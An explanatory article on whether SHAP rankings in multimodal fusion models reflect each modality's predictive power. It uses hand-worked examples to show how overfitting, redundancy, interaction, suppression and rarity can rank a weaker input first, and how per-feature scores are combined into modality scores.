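# Whether SHAP rankings show what drives a multimodal model's predictions, and why a weaker modality can rank first

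## What SHAP computes, and four meanings of a strong modality

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for dividing a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it as a common framework for several older explanation techniques. It is based on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for splitting the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. SHAP gives each input to a prediction a number, called its attribution, which is positive if the input pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Researchers then average the absolute values of these attributions over many cases and plot the averages in a bar chart, with the largest at the top.

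Researchers increasingly apply SHAP to fusion models, which combine several kinds of data, or modalities, such as brain scans, clinical notes and genetic results, into one prediction. Alzheimer's research has many examples. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a model that uses MRI scans and clinical data. Among the clinical inputs, the patient's first score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, ranked highest by SHAP value. *Predicting long-term progression of Alzheimer’s disease using a multimodal deep learning model* also adds up SHAP values by modality, with totals of 58.51 for clinical data, 50.05 for genetic data, 21.84 for the interaction of imaging with clinical data, and 10.30 for imaging.

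Readers who see those figures will probably conclude that genetic data was about five times as useful as scans for predicting the disease. The paper encourages this conclusion by presenting the analysis as showing how each kind of data contributes to the model's "predictive capability". Whether SHAP supports it depends on what SHAP values measure.

### Dividing one prediction

The calculation starts from a value function, v(S), which assigns a value to the model when only the inputs in a set S are present. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee define this value as the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the absent ones have to be replaced with reference values (a mean, zeros, or draws from other patients), and the choice of reference affects the result.

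Take a made-up model that reads a brain scan and a set of clinical notes and outputs a probability of Alzheimer's disease. For one patient it gives:

| Inputs present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Scan only | 0.40 |
| Notes only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Adding the scan first raises the output from 0.30 to 0.40, a change of 0.10. Adding it after the notes raises the output from 0.60 to 0.90, a change of 0.30. The scan's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.20. The notes add 0.30 when they come first and 0.50 when they come after the scan, so their Shapley value is 0.40. The two Shapley values sum to 0.60, the difference between the output with neither input (0.30) and the output with both (0.90).

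*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the same game another way, into what an image adds by itself, what a text adds by itself, and their interaction. In the example, the scan adds 0.10 by itself and the notes add 0.30 by themselves. The interaction is the remaining 0.20, which appears only when both are present. The Shapley value gives half of the interaction to each modality, so the scan's share is 0.20. A scan that added 0.20 with or without the notes would get the same share. The interaction can also be negative, for instance when both modalities carry much the same evidence and the second one adds little to the first.

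For any number of inputs d, the Shapley value of input i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all inputs and S runs over every group that leaves i out. The bracket is the change in output when i joins the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when one shuffles all the inputs into a random order. With three modalities, for example, a modality enters an empty model with probability 1/3, joins each of the other two singly with probability 1/6, and arrives last with probability 1/3.

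Shapley proved that this is the only rule meeting four conditions, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list as axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the output with all inputs minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: an input that never makes any difference gets zero.
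- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof also explains why interactions are split evenly. Any value function v can be written as a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, in which a group earns 1 if it contains certain required members and 0 otherwise. In each game, symmetry and efficiency give the required members equal shares, and the null-player condition gives everyone else zero. Linearity then combines these shares using the same weights. The axioms determine how to divide any v, and none of them refers to accuracy.

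Exact calculation generally requires the value of every subset, which means 4 values for two modalities, 32 for five, and more than a million for twenty separate features. Several methods reduce this work. KernelSHAP approximates the Shapley values of any model by running it on a sample of subsets and fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) presented in *Explainable AI for Trees*, computes them exactly and quickly for models built from decision trees. DeepSHAP approximates them for neural networks by passing contributions, measured against a reference, backwards through the layers. It is exact for some simple networks, and Sarpong and Commey class it as an empirical heuristic for more complex ones. Estimation error is a problem, but removing it would not change what a SHAP value measures, which is a share of the output.

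### From single cases to a ranking

The usual ranking comes from the mean absolute SHAP value over n cases:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j(x^{(k)})\bigr|$$

φ_j(x^(k)) is input j's contribution to the prediction for case k. When a modality consists of many features, researchers usually also sum over its features, which has its own difficulties.

Without the absolute value, an input that adds 0.20 for half the patients and subtracts 0.20 for the other half would average to zero, although it moves every prediction. But taking the absolute value removes the effect's direction, and averaging hides how the effect is spread. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (the TreeSHAP paper) show this with a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 people and 79 features. Beside the standard bar chart, they put a "beeswarm" plot with one dot per person. The dots show that being male raised the predicted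 risk, and that several medical tests with short bars had a very large effect for a few people but little for most. In the Alzheimer's model that ranked the cognitive score first, the score's effect varied by diagnosis. It was large for the "healthy" and "Alzheimer's disease" outputs, but for mild cognitive impairment the score's SHAP values clustered around zero, and age and a digit test had a wider spread.

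A beeswarm plot restores the sign and spread of the SHAP values, which the bar chart omits. Neither plot shows whether the predictions were right, because the SHAP formula does not use the true outcomes. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients. If every diagnosis in the test file were flipped, its accuracy would fall to 10%, but the SHAP ranking would stay exactly the same. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) leaves the SHAP summary plot outside its main scope because the plot depends only on the prediction function, not on the ground truth.

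### Four quantities called importance

People who call a modality "strong" or "important" may mean any of four quantities. In another invented example, guessing gets 50% right on a diagnostic task, and a fusion model of scans and notes gets 85%.

| Quantity | What one measures | Scans | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy | Accuracy of a model trained on that modality alone | 80% | 70% |
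| Removal loss | Drop in the trained fusion model when one withholds the modality | 85 − 65 = 20 points | 85 − 55 = 30 points |
| Retraining loss | Drop when one trains a new model without the modality | 85 − 70 = 15 points | 85 − 80 = 5 points |
| Reliance | Movement of the fusion model's output when the modality changes | Needs outputs, not accuracies | Needs outputs, not accuracies |

Scans are the stronger modality by standalone accuracy and retraining loss, but notes are stronger by removal loss. These results are compatible because the scans hold more information about the diagnosis, while this fusion model relies more on the notes.

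All of these measures have long been used under other names. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, discuss standalone accuracy as "univariate predictors" and retraining loss as "feature ablation". The most common form of removal loss is the permutation test, which shuffles an input's values among patients and measures how much the error grows.

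The measures can give different results even on simple data, as two examples from Ewald and colleagues show. In the first, two inputs are independent coin flips and the outcome is 1 when they differ. Neither input alone predicts the outcome better than chance, but the two together predict it perfectly. In the second, one input equals the outcome and the other is a slightly noisy copy of the first. The copy predicts the outcome very well alone, yet dropping it and retraining the model does not reduce performance.

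In a stranger case from their simulation, they drew 10,000 observations with five inputs and fitted a linear model with pairwise interactions. Two of the inputs, x₁ and its near-copy x₂, had nothing to do with the outcome. The model explained over 99% of the variance in test data, but it also contained the useless term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two halves of this term cancel on ordinary data. Shuffling x₁ alone breaks the cancellation and sharply increases the error, so the permutation test marks x₁ as relevant. This correctly reflects that the model contains x₁, but it would be wrong to conclude that x₁ predicts the outcome.

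SHAP computed on a model's output measures reliance, at least in the common version that fills in absent inputs without regard to the ones present. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a behavioural-science paper that reports both permutation importance and SHAP, explains that permutation importance concerns out-of-sample predictive performance, while SHAP concerns the impact of a feature's value on the prediction. In their comparison of importance methods, Covert and colleagues, including two of SHAP's inventors, also classify mean absolute SHAP as unrelated to performance gains. *Regional Explanations* (2026) is slightly more cautious and calls it unclear whether the value function behind single-case SHAP represents predictive power at all.

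A SHAP ranking can therefore reflect what drives the model's predictions without reflecting each modality's predictive power. If the fusion model in the table relies most on the notes, a SHAP chart that ranks notes first is right about the model. Someone who stops collecting scans because of that chart has still made a mistake, and more accurate SHAP values would not have prevented it.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't help with the second question either. The MRI-and-clinical Alzheimer's paper compared its SHAP ranking with one from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference to the input. The rank correlation was 0.94 in one group of patients and 0.96 in another, which is decent evidence that the ranking is not an artifact of one method. But both methods start from the model's output, so their agreement is not evidence about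 accuracy.

The two questions have the same answer in one situation. Covert and colleagues consider a measure closely related to the SHAP ranking, which divides up the variance of the model's output. They prove that it matches a division of predictive power when the error measure is squared error and the model is the best possible predictor. The gap should be small for a model close to that ideal, but a fusion model trained on a modest number of patients may well not be.

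### Shapley values for accuracy

Since the axioms hold for any value function, replacing the output with a measure of performance in the same formula gives a performance-based Shapley value. In SAGE, Covert and colleagues' version, v(S) is the reduction in the model's average loss when it has the inputs in S, compared with always giving the mean prediction. The shares then add up to the model's total predictive power, and calculating each v(S) requires the true outcomes.

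Applying SHAP to a model's loss can reveal some things that output-based SHAP cannot. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues did this with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, after deliberately swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the share of the loss attributed to one of the rooms changed abruptly when the labels were swapped.

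Covert and colleagues also tested whether such scores track predictive power. They drew thousands of random subsets of features, trained a new model on each, and correlated its performance with the summed importance of its features. On a bank-marketing dataset, the correlation was 0.99 for SAGE and about the same for permutation tests. On breast-cancer data with 50 genes, SAGE reached 0.86, slightly behind standalone accuracy at 0.87. On images of handwritten digits, no method exceeded 0.49, and retraining loss scored −0.45 because a retrained model can do without any single pixel. They didn't test mean absolute SHAP, so the experiment shows only that performance-based scores roughly track predictive power.

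When the players are modalities, there are few enough subsets to evaluate them all, but one must still choose whether to keep the model fixed or retrain it for each subset. *ShapKO* (2026) evaluates the current model on validation data without retraining it, using stand-ins for the absent modalities and accuracy or a similar score as v(S). It then hides the dominant modalities more often during further training. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, train a separate predictor for every subset. With ideal predictors and the standard classification loss, v(S) is then the information the modalities in S carry about the outcome. *Lluna* (2026), which uses a fixed model, warns that its values describe how that model uses the modalities, not the effect of retraining without one.

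The choice can reverse a ranking. In the table above, the fixed fusion model is right 50% of the time with neither input, 55% with scans only, 65% with notes only and 85% with both. This gives scans 12.5 points and notes 22.5. Retraining changes only the single-modality figures, to 80% for scans and 70% for notes, and scans then get 22.5 points and notes 12.5.

With only two modalities, the one with the higher value alone always has the higher Shapley value. Each gets half the interaction, so the difference between their Shapley values is v(scans) − v(notes). Removal loss measured with the same value function gives the same order. If two rankings of the same two modalities disagree, the reversal must therefore come from a change in the value function or from averaging absolute values. With a third modality, the Shapley and removal orders can differ even under the same value function, because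 the two modalities being compared may interact with the third to different degrees.

Results with more modalities show that even accuracy-based credit can differ widely from standalone accuracy. *Lluna* reports a task with audio, vision and subtitles on which the subtitles had a mean contribution of −0.007 nats (a unit of information), meaning they slightly hurt on average, but had positive interactions of about 0.029 with each of the other two modalities. *Merit* (2026) covers decoding attention from five modalities, including EEG, the recording of electrical activity in the brain. A model using EEG alone reached an accuracy of 0.479, against 0.288 for a model with no input, a gain of 0.19. In seven versions of the fused model, EEG's Shapley credit was between 0.08 and 0.12. The credit is probably smaller than the gain partly because the other modalities already supply some of what EEG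 offers, and a fused model may also make poorer use of EEG than a model that has nothing else.

Some researchers also dispute whether averaging over all subsets is the right way to measure predictive power. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) explains that a performance-based Shapley value is a weighted average of leave-one-out losses over every possible submodel, including many that nobody would use. *Regional Explanations* argues that an input's average over all submodels may reveal little about its role in the best ones. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that SAGE does not meet the predictive-power criterion its inventors set for it.

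## Worked calculations in which an exact Shapley ranking puts the weaker input first

A SHAP ranking can put a weak input first even when every Shapley value behind it is exact. Five models small enough to solve by hand show how overfitting, redundancy, interaction, suppression and rarity can cause this. Unless stated otherwise, the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and absent inputs are replaced with values drawn from other cases, regardless of the values of the inputs that are present.

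Four of the five models are linear, meaning that they multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give the contribution of an input to such a model as

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where β_i is the input's weight and μ_i is its mean. If the input is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value of this expression is |β_i|σ√(2/π), or about 0.80 times the weight times the spread.

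In the table, an input's standalone accuracy is the share of the target's variance that the best possible model could explain from that input alone. Its removal loss is how much the trained model's mean squared error rises when the input is held at its mean.

| Example | Input | SHAP score | Standalone accuracy | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Noise x₂ | 0.96 | 0% | −1.44 |
| Overfitting | Signal x₁ | 0.80 | 50% | 1.00 |
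| Redundancy | Weak input w | 0.24 | 8% | 0.09 |
| Redundancy | Each of four copies of s | 0.20 | 92% | 0.06 |
| Interaction | b and c, each | 0.50 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Interaction | a | 0.30 | 8% | 0.09 |
| Suppression | n | 0.80 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Suppression | Each of two copies of s + n | 0.56 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Rarity | Common marker | 0.150 | 8% | 0.02 |
| Rarity | Rare marker | 0.099 | 92% | 0.25 |

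In all five examples, the input with the higher SHAP score has the lower standalone accuracy. Removal loss gives the same order as SHAP in the redundancy, interaction and suppression examples, and the opposite order in the overfitting and rarity examples. Every model except the overfitted one predicts its target perfectly, so poor training cannot explain why the weaker input ranks first in those four.

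### Overfitting

Suppose the target is y = x₁ + noise, with a noise variance of one, and training produces the model f = x₁ + 1.2x₂. Although x₂ is unrelated to the target, its SHAP score is 1.2 times that of x₁ because its weight is 1.2 times as large. Fixing x₂ at zero would lower the squared error by 1.2², or 1.44. The ranking correctly shows that the model's output moves more with x₂ than with x₁, but it is useless for judging which input helps predict the target.

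Pure noise can rank first even in a model that predicts better than the mean does. The model above does worse than always predicting the mean, so anyone who checked its error on new data would discard it. Halving both weights gives f = 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂, which has a squared error of 1.61, against 2.00 for always predicting the mean. The order stays the same, with scores of 0.48 for the noise and 0.40 for the signal.

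A noise input gets a weight this large mostly when the sample is small. If the noise in the target has a standard deviation of 3, fitting the two-input model to 20 cases by least squares typically gives x₂ a weight about 0.7 away from zero, and the weight exceeds 1.2 in absolute value about one time in ten. With 200 cases, the typical distance from zero is 0.2, and a weight of 1.2 practically never occurs.

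Noise inputs also get non-zero SHAP values in more complicated models. *LLpowershap* (2024), which presents a method for choosing inputs, notes that tree-based models sometimes split on noise and that explainers then give it credit, so a value above zero is a poor test of whether an input is informative. The method instead applies Shapley values to the loss and compares each real input with the most influential of five artificial noise inputs. It also keeps the sign of the values. In the overfitting example, x₁ reduces the loss by 1.00 and the noise input x₂ increases it by 1.44, so taking absolute values would rank the noise first again.

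A permutation test would give x₂ a score of exactly zero, because shuffled noise does as much harm as the original noise. This score would correctly show that x₂ doesn't help the model, but not that the model would perform better without it.

### Redundancy

Now suppose that four inputs are identical copies of one signal, s, and that a fifth input, w, is independent of them. The target is s + 0.3w. A model can spread the weight of the signal evenly over its copies:

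$$f=0.25\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)+0.3\,w$$

Each copy scores 0.20 and w scores 0.24, so w ranks first. Yet any single copy could explain 92% of the target's variance, while w could explain only 8%.

In this example the model's weights split the credit, but the Shapley calculation can also split it. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) calculates that a perfectly correlated partner halves an input's Shapley value. The input makes its full contribution when it is added before its partner and almost none when it is added after, and the two orders are equally likely. With four copies, each comes first in a quarter of the orders. This argument assumes that absent inputs are filled in from those present, so that any one copy reveals the others. Filling them in this way in the five-input model also gives each copy 0.25s, so changing the rule would not correct the ranking.

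The rule does matter if the model puts the signal's whole weight on one copy. This model makes exactly the same predictions on real data, but with draws from other cases, the chosen copy now scores 0.80 and the other three score zero. The data favour neither solution, which is one reason rankings can change when somebody retrains a model.

The ranking is correct for each separate input, because changing one copy while holding the others fixed moves the output less than the same change in w. This does not mean that w matters more than the signal s, since summing the four copies' Shapley values before taking absolute values gives s a score of 0.80, well above w's.

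Grouping works if the copies are, say, four measures of brain volume from the same scan, but not if the redundancy lies between modalities. For example, a scan, a set of clinical notes, a blood test and a memory test might each reveal the severity of a disease equally well, while w is a genetic result. Genetics then ranks first out of five, although each of the other four would be far more accurate alone. If only three modalities shared the signal, each would score 0.27 and genetics would come last. Each modality is already a single input, so the only way to group them is to merge the four that share the signal, which would remove the comparison between them that the ranking was supposed to provide.

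The problem remains when Shapley values are used to divide up accuracy instead of the model's output. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which X₁ is a random number, X₂ is X₁ plus fresh noise, X₃ is X₂ plus more noise, and the target is X₃ plus noise again. Each step adds one unit of variance. X₃ alone explains three units of the target's variance, and X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known. But they do help when they come before X₃, so averaging the explained variance over all six orders gives X₁, X₂ and X₃ shares of 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. X₁ and X₂ together get more than a third of the credit. *MinShap* concludes that ranking by Shapley value need not recover the best subset of inputs.

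If we add an independent input that explains two units of variance, its share is 2, which ranks it ahead of X₃ at 1.83, even though X₃ alone explains three units. Neither overfitting nor ignoring the true outcomes can cause this reversal, because these Shapley values are based on performance and use the best possible predictor for every subset.

Retraining loss also penalises redundancy, and more severely. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, measured retraining loss for a model that predicts the quality ratings of 6,496 wines from their chemistry. Citric acidity was among the best predictors on its own, but its retraining loss suggested that it was irrelevant, because volatile acidity provided most of the same information.

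### Interaction

The interaction example has three inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$f=0.3\,a+b\,c$$

The target equals f. As with the two coin flips described earlier, neither b nor c predicts the target on its own. The input a does predict it slightly on its own, yet a scores 0.30 while b and c each score 0.50.

The 0.50 is half of the interaction. If b joins before c, the unknown c averages to zero, so b changes nothing. If b joins after c, b adds the full term bc. So b's Shapley value is bc/2, which is always +0.5 or −0.5.

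The same equal split applies to larger interactions. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives a formula in which an input gets its own effect, half of each two-way interaction it is part of, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Fumagalli and colleagues compare how different measures treat a two-way interaction. An input tested alone gets none of it, the input's Shapley value includes half, and withholding the input from the full model removes all of it. Standalone accuracy, SHAP and removal loss will therefore naturally rank inputs differently when a model has strong interactions.

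The SHAP ranking is right about this model, and it is also a better guide to accuracy than the inputs' standalone results. The interaction accounts for 1.00 of the target's variance of 1.09. Anyone who screened the inputs by standalone accuracy would keep a, drop b and c, and explain only 8% of the variance. If b came from a scan and c from a blood test, both modalities would seem to have no predictive value in separate trials.

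Equal division can also produce the opposite mistake. If the interaction is a product of four inputs instead of two, each scores 0.25 and input a ranks first with 0.30, even though withholding any one of the four would still remove the whole term.

Interactions can change an attribution's sign as well as its size. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model trained to judge film reviews. Alone, the word "but" made the score more negative. Its Shapley value was positive, because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". A reader would probably agree that "but" makes this sentence more positive.

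A more serious problem is that the score does not show whether it comes from synergy or redundancy. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that Shapley values divide both by the same uniform rule and so mix them together. If inputs are +1 or −1, an input with a weight of 0.25 on a signal that three others also carry gets the same score as an input in a four-way product with a weight of one. The redundant input can be dropped and the model retrained without losing accuracy, but dropping an input from the product ruins the predictions.

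Even the accuracy of every possible subset of inputs may not distinguish interaction from overlap. In one of König and colleagues' examples, the target is the sum of two independent inputs, and each explains half of its variance. In another version, the inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and the target also contains their product, multiplied by √6. Each input again explains exactly half, and the two together explain everything, because the interaction adds as much joint accuracy as the overlap takes away. To separate the two effects, König and colleagues fit an additional model that cannot contain interactions between the two groups of inputs being compared. They applied this method to house prices in 20,433 Californian districts and found that the high retraining losses for longitude and latitude came mostly from interactions. Income and closeness to the ocean were useful alone but got low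 scores because other inputs carried the same information.

### Suppression

In the fourth example, an input ranks first because it cancels noise in the others. Suppose a patient has two scans in one session. Each contains the disease signal s plus the same disturbance n from the patient's movements. A motion sensor records n and nothing else. The model averages the scans and subtracts the sensor reading:

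$$f=\tfrac12(s+n)+\tfrac12(s+n)-n=s$$

This recovers the signal perfectly. Each scan has a weight of one half and a standard deviation of √2, so it scores 0.56. The sensor ranks first with a score of 0.80, even though it is statistically unrelated to the disease.

Statisticians call an input like the motion sensor a suppressor. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to identify an unusually high reading. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) stress that an optimal model must use a suppressor if there is one, so using it is not a defect of training.

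*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) works through a numerical medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But given a high reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it offers another explanation. Conventional Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. This is a correct way to interpret the test result, but it would be absurd to conclude that eating carbohydrates protects against diabetes.

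The exact theory comes from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They study a target of +1 or −1 and two inputs with correlated noise, only the first of which contains the target. With noise standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear classifier gives the inputs weights of

$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

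where α is a scaling constant. The SHAP values are αx₁ and −αc(s₁/s₂)x₂, so the suppressor gets a non-zero value whenever the noise is correlated. Filling in absent inputs from the ones present changes the formula but does not bring the suppressor to zero. Nor do permutation tests. Wilming and colleagues add that looking only at the top of the ranking is no safeguard, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input.

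That warning applies to weights, but not to mean absolute SHAP in their two-input model. A suppressor gets a large weight when its own spread is small, and SHAP multiplies the weight by the spread. The suppressor's score is therefore 0.80α|c|s₁. The informative input always scores higher because it contains the signal as well as noise of spread s₁. In one setting they plot, with a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are nearly equal in size, at 0.71 for the suppressor and 0.70 for the informative input, but the SHAP scores are 0.40 for the suppressor and 0.79 for the informative input.

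A suppressor ranks first only when something else is also present, which in the scan example is redundancy between the two scans. With one scan and one sensor, the scan would score 1.13 and the sensor 0.80. Adding the second scan splits the scans' credit between them but leaves the sensor's credit whole. Summing the two scans' scores would put them ahead of the sensor again, but if the two noisy measurements came from different modalities, their scores would stay separate and the sensor would still rank first.

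Other versions of the Shapley value do not reliably fix this. Filling in absent inputs from those present gives the sensor 0.38 and each scan 0.30. A performance-based Shapley value, which scores each subset by the variance its best predictor explains, gives all three inputs exactly one third. With three scans instead of two, the sensor would lead by 0.38 to 0.21. Wilming and colleagues found one value function that gives the suppressor zero. It credits each input in the trained model with its weight times its correlation with the target, and a suppressor's correlation is zero. When they retrained a model for each subset, the suppressor's value was again non-zero.

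Whether the ranking is right about the model depends on what changing an input means. If only the sensor reading changes and the scans stay the same, the output changes by the full amount, and the SHAP score correctly measures this. But if the patient really moves more, the scans change too, the disturbance cancels, and the output stays the same. The model's output is statistically independent of n. Haufe and colleagues say that examples like this call into question what it means for a model to "use" an input.

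### Rarity

The last example involves no noise, overlap or interaction. A model adds 5 to its output for patients with a rare genetic marker, found in 1% of cases, and 0.3 for patients with a common one, found in 50%. The markers are independent, and each takes the value 0 or 1.

For the rare marker, the SHAP value is 4.95 in the 1% of patients who carry it and −0.05 in everyone else. The average magnitude is

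$$0.01\times4.95+0.99\times0.05=0.099$$

The common marker's absolute Shapley value is 0.15 in every patient, so it ranks first. Yet the rare marker accounts for 92% of the target's variance, and fixing it at its mean adds eleven times as much squared error as fixing the common marker at its mean.

The reversal comes from averaging absolute SHAP values. Averaging their squares instead would give the rare marker 0.2475 and the common one 0.0225, which equal their removal losses. For normally distributed inputs, both averages give the same order because the average magnitude is always the same fraction of the standard deviation. For a marker that is nearly always absent, the average magnitude is much smaller than the standard deviation.

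The ranking can be right even about accuracy, depending on how error is measured. If we use absolute error, replacing the rare marker with the best constant raises the average error by 0.05, while doing the same to the common marker raises it by 0.15, so the common marker is the stronger one by this measure.

The ranking also depends on which patients are in the sample. If 1.6% of them carried the rare marker, its score would be 0.157 and it would rank first. A clinic that sees slightly more carriers would get the opposite ranking from the same model.

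### Whether importance should require association

A defender of SHAP can reasonably reply that the method is working correctly in the cases of interaction and suppression. The models use b, c and the motion sensor, and withholding any of them ruins the predictions. Standalone accuracy is the misleading measure here, because it suggests discarding inputs that the best model needs.

Critics answer that most people want a ranking to reflect each input's statistical relation to the target rather than its influence on the model's decision. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes these two meanings of importance and argues that an input should be called important only if it has such a relation. Haufe and colleagues express this requirement as the "statistical association property", which SHAP lacks. An attribution method has the property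 if a non-zero score always means that the input, taken alone, is statistically associated with the target.

Their case rests on how people use the scores. People may assume that an input with a high score is associated with the outcome being predicted, which the score does not guarantee. A doctor who sees a diagnostic model give high importance to something unrelated to the disease may reject a good model. An auditor who finds that a hiring model puts weight on sex may conclude that it discriminates, when the model may be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another input. A researcher who looks for treatments among the top-ranked inputs may choose one that changes the model's output but not the patient's condition.

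As a general definition of importance, though, the requirement is too strict, because it excludes b and c, which together determine almost the entire target. Martin and Haufe accept this and call measures that test one input at a time insufficient. Their example, a product of two coin flips, shows this only if the flips are coded as +1 and −1, because with 0 and 1 each flip would be informative alone.

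König and colleagues give an example in which the requirement excludes a direct cause. Doing the homework adds four points to a student's exam score, and attending a review session adds two. Students who did the homework mostly skip the session, so attendees and non-attendees have the same average score, and attendance alone does not predict the score. A SHAP ranking of the correct model would give homework a value of 2 and the session a value of 1, in proportion to their real effects, whereas a test of association would discard the session.

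So SHAP gives credit both to inputs that help produce the outcome and to inputs that only clean up a measurement, and a test of association can reject both. It is hard to do better with data alone, as the interaction example shows if we drop a, so that the target is y = bc. Because every value is +1 or −1, this is the same equation as c = yb. In the first reading, b and c jointly produce the outcome. In the second, c measures an outcome that already exists, and b is a suppressor, a fault that sometimes reverses the measurement's sign. Both readings give the same data and the same best model, so any score calculated only from the data and the model must treat b the same way in both.

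Martin and Haufe's proposed cc-Shapley value adds the missing information as a causal diagram. To measure one input's contribution, it treats the others as set by intervention instead of merely observed. Under the first reading of y = bc, it gives b a value of bc/2, the same as ordinary SHAP. Under the second, it gives b zero, because setting c by intervention breaks c's connection with the outcome and leaves b with nothing to correct. It also gives breakfast zero in the diabetes example. However, someone has to supply the diagram, and nobody may know it for a clinical model with hundreds of inputs.

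In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue against looking for one correct definition and instead define several ways in which an input can be irrelevant: the model's function ignores it, it has no association with the target, it adds no information beyond the other inputs, the best achievable error is the same without it, or intervening on it does not change the distribution of outcomes. The noise input in the overfitting example is irrelevant in every sense except the first. The motion sensor has no association with the disease and no effect on it, but the best achievable error is higher without it.

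Their causal definition can also miss a real cause. If b and c do produce the outcome, setting b to +1 for everyone would reverse the outcome in each case where b had been −1, but the overall mix of outcomes would stay the same, so b would count as causally irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues think an analyst should choose the definition that suits the decision. A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses should keep the motion sensor, and a researcher looking for signs of the disease should disregard it, even though both would see the same SHAP chart with the sensor at the top.

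## How feature scores are added up into a modality score

Most of the calculations above treated each modality as a single input, but real models rarely receive data that way. A scan may enter as thousands of pixels, and a doctor's notes as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes to represent the text. SHAP gives each number its own value, and the researcher then has to combine these values into one score for each modality. The Shapley axioms don't specify how. Published studies use several rules, and the choice can change which modality ranks first.

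### The rules in use

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, measure how much models that read images and text rely on each of the two. They compute a Shapley value for every text token (a word or part of one) and every image patch. They then add up the absolute values within each modality and turn the totals into shares:

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}|\phi_j|,\qquad \Phi_I=\sum_{j=1}^{n_I}|\phi_j|,\qquad \text{text share}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

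Here n_T is the number of tokens and n_I the number of patches. They take absolute values to measure whether a token is active, whichever way it pushes the prediction. The modality with more pieces could get the larger total, so they cut the image into more and smaller patches when the text is longer, which keeps the number of pieces similar in both modalities. Most of their images had 16 patches.

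Verma, Magazzù and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-attention enables deep learning on limited omics-imaging-clinical data*, used the same formula for three modalities. Their two models predict the survival of 130 lung cancer patients from CT scans, gene activity and clinical records. Clinical data had the largest share in both models, at 0.48 and 0.45, although images alone predicted survival about as well. The concordance index, on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.57 for images and 0.55 for clinical data, with a spread of about 0.1 between runs. Scans had a larger share than genes in the first model (0.36 and 0.16) but a smaller share in the second (0.25 and 0.30). This reversal is hard to interpret because the SHAP analysis scored compressed versions of the scans and genes in the first model, but the pixels and genes themselves in the second.

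Other researchers correct for the number of features. *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* (Mu, Bibars and colleagues, 2026) analysed video calls with 39 people. It used twelve sets of features, ranging from a few emotion scores to an embedding of 8,192 numbers from the language model LLaMA-65B. To stop the large sets from dominating, the researchers divided each set's total by its number of features before computing the shares. After this correction, a set of 8,192 features ties with a ten-feature set only if its total is about 819 times as large.

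The LLaMA embedding and two other large embeddings ranked near the bottom, which Mu and colleagues took to confirm that such embeddings suit the task poorly. The embeddings also predicted worse, with an AUC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance) about 0.11 below the best models. But dividing by size would have lowered their ranking anyway, so the ranking adds little to the evidence from accuracy.

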